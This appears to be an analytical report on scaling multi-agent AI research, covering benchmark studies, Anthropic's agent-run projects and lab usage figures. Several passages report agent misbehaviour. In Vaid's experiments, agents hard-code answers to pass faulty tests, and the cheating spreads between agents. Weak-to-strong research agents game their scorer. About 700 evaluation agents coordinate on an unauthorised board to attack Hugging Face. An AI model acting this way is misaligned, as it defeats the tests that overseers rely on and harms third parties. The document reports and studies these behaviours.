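Results look better for groups when each agent has its own budget. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents wrote their findings to a shared store and searched it when they needed something, so they didn't have to read everything the others wrote. On BrowseComp-Plus, going from one agent to sixteen raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 38.1% to 65.3%. The best arrangement in Kim and colleagues' main comparison gained an average of 9% on the same benchmark.

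Agents in the larger groups each did less searching. With a stronger model, Claude-5-Sonnet, an agent used the task's search tools 134 times alone and 80 times in a group of eight. The eight agents shared the work successfully, but together they made about 640 calls, nearly five times as many as one agent working alone.

*Agensh* (2026) reports the largest groups. Agents running on GPT-5.6-sol had six hours to reproduce existing software, and the score was the percentage of tests that the result passed:

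| Agents | Average over five programs | Pandoc (a document converter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

These results don't show the fall that Li and colleagues found beyond a handful of agents. But 128 agents scored only 1.5 times as high as one, and on pandoc the last 896 agents added about four percentage points. These ratios can't be converted into the parallel penalty, because the remaining tests may be much harder than the first.

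### Fifty attempts at a hard problem

Agents don't need to coordinate at all if they can work separately and a reliable test can pick out a correct answer. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy has a 5% chance of success (p = 0.05) and 50 copies try independently (n = 50), the probability that they all fail is 0.95^50, or about 0.077, so the group succeeds 92.3% of the time. Fourteen attempts give slightly better than even odds, and 90 give a 99% chance.

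The test has to rarely accept wrong answers. Of 50 attempts, on average 2.5 will be right and 47.5 wrong. If the test accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, it will pass nearly five bad answers along with the 2.5 good ones, and more attempts won't improve that ratio.

If there is no test to check answers, the group can vote instead. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tried this with 13 small open models and up to 30 copies of each. On school mathematics problems, going from two copies to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Adding voters makes the group more likely to choose the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong.

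### Copies that fail on the same problems

Even with a perfect test, the formula assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. A success rate of 5% might instead mean that the model can solve a few problems easily and has no chance on the rest. In that case, 50 copies will mostly fail on the same problems. The right calculation is to apply the formula to each problem separately and average the results. The table shows four models that all succeed on 5% of single attempts.

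| How the 5% arises | Correlation between two copies' results | Success with 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance on every problem | 0 | 92% |
| 10% chance on half the problems, none on the rest | 0.05 | 50% |
| 50% chance on a tenth of the problems, none on the rest | 0.47 | 10% |
| Certain success on a twentieth of the problems, none on the rest | 1 | 5% |

A correlation of only 0.05, which would be hard to notice in a small experiment, nearly halves the group's success rate. Real correlations are much higher, averaging 0.78 among Fortuna and Bertalanič's models. On the school mathematics problems, one copy was right 34.3% of the time. The simple formula predicts that at least one of 30 copies will almost always be right, but this happened only 54.4% of the time, about what the formula predicts for two copies.

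When copies vote or average their answers, the number of independent opinions they are worth is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The number of independent votes that correlated attempts are worth can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which covers a mathematics competition for AI, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. Extra copies help less with rough numerical estimates, where *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two copies. At that correlation, 30 copies are worth 1.1 independent votes.

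*Model Capability Dominates* reports that telling the copies to approach the problem in different ways didn't help, and that using a better model mattered far more. Making answers more random didn't help Fortuna and Bertalanič's voters either, because the added variety produced different wrong answers. Combining different models was more promising for numerical estimates, where five models from different developers together had 26% less error than their average member and beat the best of them. On questions with a definite answer, however, the best group of five was right 83.2% of the time, while its strongest member alone was right 86.8% of the time.

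Some of this correlation comes from the difficulty of the problems, and a team of people would also tend to fail on the same ones. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested how well copies predict their teammates in a cooperative card game, attributes most of the copies' joint failures to shared difficulty. Only the rest of the correlation is a disadvantage of copies compared with human staff.

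Fortuna and Bertalanič's results probably exaggerate the problem for the best current models. The models they tested had at most 20 billion weights, and most answered before reasoning. The two that reasoned first had a lower correlation (0.66 against 0.81) and gained three to seven percentage points from voting.

### Cheating that spreads

The formula leaves out the influence that copies can have on each other in a working group. Vaid (2026) shows in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that this influence can change how they behave. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

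The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An honest agent could either report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. A cheating agent wrote code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

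In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the shared file that later spread the cheating was still empty. Vaid traced these first cheats to a sentence in the team instructions which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated.

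Some agents still copied cheats after they were caught. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still copied it after a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents can learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat, even though it no longer looks permitted.

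Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of whom saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On the second problem, no other agent cheated, so a single cheater doesn't always cause cheating to spread.

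The results also depend on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not be true of every Claude model, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A safety test of gpt-5.6-luna working alone would have recorded 7% cheating and missed the 94%. But an evaluator could have discovered the problem without a large group, since in many of the experiments Vaid only showed an agent a file with a cheat planted in it. Giving one agent the kind of material it would get from other agents can reveal how it responds to them. Measuring how far a cheat spreads, or whether warnings arrive in time, requires a group.

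Ordinary tests can also miss whether models are willing to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested models that were told to maximise their group's revenue and faced no penalty for helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

This kind of influence is harder to measure outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. Bad behaviour seemed to spread through the group, but the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding which agents saw a cheat.

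### How far this is from a lab

The experiments mostly use small groups and short tasks:

| Study | Agents in a group | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly 3 or 4, up to 9 | Benchmark tasks; the finance questions take an expert 15–30 minutes |
| Li and colleagues | Up to 8 | Exam questions, three rounds of discussion |
| Wu and colleagues | Up to 32 | Small web applications; the surgical team took a few minutes on each |
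| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Up to 30 | Exam questions and numerical estimates |
| Vaid | 4 to 256 | Programming problems, up to 20 tool uses per attempt |
| *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* | Up to 16 on all benchmarks, 128 on two | Benchmark tasks, some with over 100 tool uses |
| *Agensh* | Up to 128, and 1,024 on one program | Reproducing software in six hours |

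The superhuman coder milestone would require 30,000 agents at a lab with 1,000 engineers. That is about 30 times the largest group in the table and over 3,000 times the largest that Kim and colleagues tested. OpenAI's definition of a research intern includes tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Kim and colleagues' groups shared an average of only 4,800 tokens, while GPT-5 used at least 100,000 on METR's one-hour software tasks. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) fits curves to benchmark results with 1, 4 and 16 agents, but warns against applying them to larger populations.

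A lab also wouldn't put all 30,000 agents on one task. It has many separate projects, and agents on different projects have little reason to talk to each other, so adding agents could work much better than in these experiments. The projects would still share code, and possibly a record of what has worked. In Vaid's experiments, one agent's cheat spread to most of its team through a shared record.

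## Agent teams given a whole project

In 2026, Anthropic gave groups of agents three jobs much closer to a lab's real work than the benchmark tasks above: a research problem in AI safety, a large piece of software and a search for new enzymes. The groups took between a day and two weeks. A single copy with the same total working time might have produced the same results later, so the groups' success doesn't prove that the jobs required more than one agent.

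### Nine agents and a weak teacher

If AI systems become smarter than people, people will have to supervise work they can't fully judge. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem in which a weak model stands in for the people. The weak model labels training examples, getting many wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researcher's job is to find a training method that makes the strong model much better than the weak one.

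Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this job to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. On the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

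The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap between them, and one that is no better than its teacher has recovered none.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, about 89 hours each, and cost about $18,000 in model use and training runs. With the accuracies in the example, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

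People chose the problem, the models, the data and the scoring method. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for studying a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents then proposed hypotheses, wrote code, trained models and decided what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls direction-setting "the only meaningful role a human played". That slightly understates the human role, since the researchers also worked hard to make the tests difficult to cheat on and disqualified entries that cheated.

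Each agent worked in an isolated environment but posted its findings to a shared forum and uploaded its code to a common store. During development, Wen and colleagues tried several ways for agents to read the forum. Keyword search worked poorly because agents could find only what they thought to look for. Copying every finding into each agent's own files worked best, because agents could then browse and come across other results.

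Without the starting points, the nine agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. They recovered not quite three times as much of the gap as the researchers had, or less than 69%. The biases that identical copies share therefore reduced the agents' performance considerably, even though the agents could read each other's results, but a short instruction to each agent prevented much of this loss.

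More detailed instructions made results worse. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas, the list leaned heavily towards a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded sensible didn't work. A fixed sequence of steps also hurt, because it led agents to run full experiments before checking the underlying assumption with a small one.

### How much the 97% means

The comparison with the two researchers makes the agents look better than they were. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total.

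The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could adapt their methods to the test. Some cheated by training a model from many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best, or by working out correct answers from small changes in the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

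Two other tasks, checking mathematical answers and computer code, were so easy to game that Wen and colleagues used them only to test finished methods. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat.

A method's results on new data are therefore better evidence than the 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, where it did about twice as well as the human-tuned methods. The runner-up recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's knowledge from before training, which was much weaker on code.

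The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train Anthropic's commercial models. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The method assumes that the teacher's labels contain errors and uses the student's preferences to correct them. The researchers measured these preferences by making the model choose between two replies and recording how strongly it favored each. On Anthropic's production data, the preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

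Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the opinions badly because they never let the model reason before it chose. They also think the failure fits a pattern in which agents find tricks that suit the particular models and data they are working with. Both explanations are plausible, and a single trial can't distinguish between them. The method tested in this trial recovered 78% of the gap on the chat task in the full study, well short of the record, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method.

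A later study by Anthropic had more success with transfer. Agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they had experimented on.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This approach avoided the difficulty with Sonnet 4 because the agents searched for a method on the model they wanted to improve, instead of taking one from a model small enough to run on a laptop. But every experiment on a large model uses much more compute.

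The later study also shows how much a comparison with people can depend on the rules. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six experienced researchers closed 20%. But the agents could test and revise their ideas, and made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise theirs. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

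### What the nine copies added

One copy working without a break would need 33 days to complete 800 hours of work, so the clearest benefit of using nine was finishing within five days. The variety of ideas came from the researchers' instructions. A single copy could have worked through the same nine starting points in turn, and it would have known the results of the first eight when it started the last.

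Some of the time saved was due to hardware. Nine agents can keep nine training runs going at once, but so can one agent with the same chips, if it can think of nine experiments worth running.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That would be difficult even on this problem. Dividing the 800 hours among 800 copies would give each copy one hour, but a single training run could take up to two, so no copy would have results to learn from when choosing the next experiment.

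Anthropic also argues that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That apparently happened here, because the score made bad ideas easy to discard. On a problem without a score, more ideas mean more work for whoever has to judge them.

### A compiler written by 16 agents

Software suits a group better, since a large program has many parts and automatic tests can check most of them. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. It had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, one of the largest programs written in C.

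The agents worked for two weeks without internet access. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

No agent was in charge. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the later one choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. A new session then started, in which the agent had no memory of the previous one and read the project's notes to find out what to do. A few agents had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or keeping the documentation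 up to date.

This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. At that stage the group was no better than a single agent, and possibly worse.

Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to be in that selection, and the agents could narrow it down further. This let different agents look for different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for those pairs.

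The fix depended on a working compiler that already existed. A team building something new would have no such reference, and might be unable to split its one enormous test into many small ones. A person also had to see the problem and redesign the test. The agents wrote the code without supervision, but Carlini says most of his effort went into their tests, feedback and working environment.

The finished compiler had several faults that Carlini tried hard to fix without full success:

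- Its programs ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of its optimisations on and all of GCC's off.
- It couldn't produce a small enough version of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. Its version took over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so it handed this part to GCC.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable.
- New features and repairs frequently broke something that had worked before.

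Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes him as saying it looked like "a competent textbook implementation", the sort a strong team of undergraduates might produce. That is impressive for two weeks and $20,000, but the compiler is far from being able to replace GCC.

The 2,000 sessions could have run one after another, since each began from written notes. If all 16 agents ran the whole time, they worked for a total of 224 days. A single agent would probably need less time, because it wouldn't have to merge conflicting changes or fix a bug that 15 others were also fixing.

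One faster copy might also have replaced the group. Writing 140 million tokens takes one copy 46 days at 35 tokens per second, but about six days at 260 tokens per second, the fast setting in the hardware tests described earlier. The faster copy could therefore have written as much as the group in less than half the time, if waiting for tests and compilations didn't slow it down, but each token would have cost more.

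Extra copies couldn't make up for skills the model lacked. Carlini had given earlier models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real program. By the end, he thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6 too. Another 16 agents would have helped with a list of separate bugs, but probably not with the code that wouldn't fit into 32 kilobytes.

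### A day-long search for enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme belongs to a family called reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Its gene sits next to a run of evenly spaced repeats, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

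*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a team of agents running on Claude Mythos 5 that were told to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and another reviewed it. Agents also created new tasks as the search went on. In 21.5 hours without human input, they collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to Anthropic's scientists.

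An agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before filing a report.

The 950 figure is the total number of sessions over the whole search (949, to be exact), not the number of agents working at once. The sessions used 215.6 million tokens. At 35 tokens per second, one copy would take about 71 days to write that much, and the group's average output equaled that of about 80 copies writing nonstop. If the total includes text the agents only read, both estimates are too high.

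It took only one agent to notice the repeats. Nobody knew where they were in the DNA, but having many agents search made it much more likely that one would look in the right place within a day. One copy working through the same tasks would have found them eventually, perhaps in the first week or perhaps in the tenth. Large groups are good at searches like this because the parts hardly depend on each other and most of them can fail without doing any harm.

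The work slowed after the search. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human scientists performed all of the laboratory work. They found that the run of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. They hadn't shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on those RNAs, and nobody knew what the system was for. More agents could suggest possible functions, but someone would still have to test those functions in the lab.

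### Had somebody already found it?

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist from the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, often using Claude. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reported that he suspected Anthropic's discovery had drawn on his research. In October, Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quoted him as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

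Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, this rules out the two most obvious ways the Copenhagen team's results could have reached the agents. The reply doesn't address the point about guidance. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction", but choosing to look for reverse transcriptases is itself high-level direction, and may have been the most valuable decision in the project.

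Both accounts could be true. An agent that searches the literature can't find unpublished work, so it could mistakenly report as new something a team in Copenhagen had known about for years. In that case the agents would have made a real discovery, but not been the first to make it. The overlap would be mildly encouraging, because it would mean specialists had independently considered the same enzymes worth years of study.

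Mestre's team had presumably spent most of its four years trying to understand the enzymes, which Anthropic's scientists had only begun to do, so the agents' day of work should not be counted as equal to those four years.

A better test of the agents' contribution would be to repeat the search with the same instructions and see how often the agents find the system again. Repeating it with broader instructions, such as looking for any unusual enzyme, would show how much the result depended on people choosing the right family. If most of the searches failed, the scientists' direction or luck would deserve more of the credit.

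### Coordination that nobody designed

In all three projects, people built the channels the agents used to cooperate. Agents can also start cooperating when their developer intends to keep them apart. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, some agents that were supposed to work separately took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR over six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack, which lasted several days. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI hadn't given them a joint project or told them to organise.

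The coordination required many copies, since a single agent would have had no others to join. But the number of participants doesn't show how much each contributed, and a few capable agents with more time might have done as much damage as 700.

The incident also undermines the assumption that separate test runs are independent. An evaluator who starts 1,200 runs would normally treat each as a measurement of what one agent does. If the agents can communicate, the evaluator is unknowingly measuring a group, and the average result may be a poor guide to how any of them would behave alone.

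## What labs' own records and staff surveys show

Projects like the compiler and the enzyme search are hard to generalise from because, as METR (2026) warned in July, labs' reports of AI contributions are biased towards successes. Internal records also cover ordinary sessions and failures. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from their records, and Anthropic has also surveyed its staff.

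Some of these figures describe a whole lab, some one employee's working day, and others a single session with an agent. The distinction matters because a lab could have three agents running for every researcher, and every researcher could feel twice as productive, without the lab's research going twice as fast.

### How many agents run beside the staff

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. That is about 25 hours of agent time for each person's eight-hour day, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

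Few people are likely to be close to that average. The median researcher used a little over $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A minority of heavy users therefore probably accounts for most of the agent time. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

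*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher ratio for August, with six hours of interactive agent time for every hour that employees worked. That figure covers employees in general, not just researchers, and counts only interactive agents, so it doesn't show that Anthropic uses agents twice as heavily as OpenAI.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). That happens to match the number in the earlier superhuman coder example, but Anthropic's figure only counts running agents and doesn't measure how fast they work.

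A running agent can spend much of its time waiting. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, all of which a monitoring system screened. If these were the same 30,000 agents, each acted about once every 80 seconds on average. In between, they were presumably either reasoning or waiting for programs to finish. An agent that waits all night for a training run would add as many hours to a lab's total as one that writes code all night.

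### One researcher's working day

OpenAI tracks how many of its researchers run four or more agents at once, and this number has been rising. The count uses each person's daily peak and includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. Someone who gives one agent a large job can qualify if that agent splits the job among three others. The measure reflects how much parallel work people start, but not how much they supervise directly.

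OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the supply of chips both rose over that period, and the records don't show how much each contributed. More experiments aren't always better, since a lab that got much better at choosing them could run fewer.

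A drop in requests for help is more convincing evidence that agents save people time, because people had no reason to stop asking unless they were getting help somewhere else. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that took over the questions. Troubleshooting is only a small part of research, though.

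OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI. The list divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, the agents used most of their tokens on code for research and infrastructure. By August, token use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. High-level planning still made up a minimal share.

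Token counts are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to cancel a project can take one sentence, while the code for its replacement might take a million tokens. The small share of tokens spent on planning is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities. Epoch AI also points out that monitoring automation requires measuring how well AI does each task, as well as listing the tasks.

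### How often a session succeeds

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. Longer tasks still required more human steering.

The analysis leaves out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could make the agents look better or worse than they are. Suppose 40 out of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all the uncertain sessions failed, to 80%, if they all succeeded. Outcomes are probably harder to judge on long research tasks than on short coding tasks, so the problem is likely to be worst for research tasks, where the results matter most.

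Anthropic defines success more strictly, counting a session only if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. By this standard, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days.

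A task that an agent finished after two corrections could count as a success in OpenAI's records and a failure in Anthropic's, so comparing the labs' success rates would be meaningless. Trends within each lab are more informative, but they reflect both better models and staff learning which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them.

### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work

Anthropic's September publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, along with measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

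The index uses a scale of automation levels proposed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. The levels in between cover AI that assists, collaborates or leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the scale to the levels used for self-driving cars. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude would be leading if an engineer asked it to find out why training had slowed down and then checked its conclusion, but collaborating if the engineer discussed each test with it before the test ran.

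In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, so people were still working alongside Claude on roughly two thirds of it. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and what part AI plays. A separate Claude model read the evidence and assigned the automation levels.

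A separate judge is useful because it has no earlier conclusion to defend. But the experiments with voting copies showed that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and two Claude models may well share a tendency to overrate Claude's part in a job. The records could also be biased towards AI, because an agent logs everything it does, while two researchers may choose the next project over lunch without writing anything down.

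Anthropic has published a check for this kind of bias in another test that uses a Claude judge. The company found 129 moments in research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and had various models suggest a next step instead. A Claude model that could see how each session ended then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time. So the judge doesn't automatically favour Claude, although it could still be somewhat biased.

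The most important check on the automation index, a review by outside evaluators, hasn't happened yet. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them about the same access as its internal risk teams, and have them monitor measures like this one. They could start by having people rate a few hundred of the tasks Claude rated, without seeing its ratings, and publishing how often the human ratings agree with Claude's.

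The rise from under 1% to 26% would be hard to interpret even if the ratings were accurate, because a small change in how people work can move a task to a higher level. If an engineer stops approving each step and approves only the finished result, Claude's role changes from collaborating to leading, even if it writes the same code. That change matters for human control but may have little effect on how fast the research goes.

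### Code per engineer

The lab records that attract the most attention are the ones about code:

| Period | Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | Claude's share of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | About the same | Low single digits |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Over 80% (May) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times | Over 90% (September) |

The third-quarter figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The earlier figures count code that engineers merged into the company's codebase. The prospectus refers to code "contributions", which may not be exactly the same, so part of the jump from 8 to 45 could come from a change in what Anthropic counted.

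The two columns are connected. If people write as much code as they did in 2024 and AI writes the rest, then:

total code, as a multiple of 2024 = 1 / (1 − AI's share)

A share of 80% gives five times as much code, 90% gives ten times, and 98% gives 50 times. The share therefore becomes less informative as it approaches 100%, since the small rise from 90% to 98% means five times as much code.

If total output were 45 times the 2024 level and people wrote no more code than before, Claude's share would be about 98%, which is consistent with "over 90%". If the share was close to 90%, the remaining code would be around 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024. Anthropic's staff probably aren't writing that much more by hand, but other software may have generated some of it. Anthropic says that the code it didn't credit to Claude in May included automatically generated files, and that its system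 for identifying Claude's code has gaps.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more useful work. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes, though useful, were worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

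Anthropic's staff also changed over this period, so the average engineer of 2026 may do a different job from the average engineer of 2024. Wilmers and colleagues avoid this problem by following the same employees over time, and find that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence that the tools raised output, though people may adopt a tool just when they start a project that needs a lot of code.

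### Do researchers really produce four times as much?

Survey respondents can consider whether the extra work was worth doing, which a count of lines of code doesn't measure, but they can also be wrong about it.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with how much they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. In a 2025 Anthropic survey, employees reported using Claude for 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. Tasks that nobody would otherwise have done made up 27% of their work with Claude, or about a sixth of all their work.

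Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, considered it very unlikely that Mythos Preview was as useful as making everyone work four times as fast. When he wrote, Anthropic had published the fourfold figure with almost no information about the survey, and had not said what the questions were or how long people spent answering them. "Four times as productive" could mean working four times as fast or having four times as many staff. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim.

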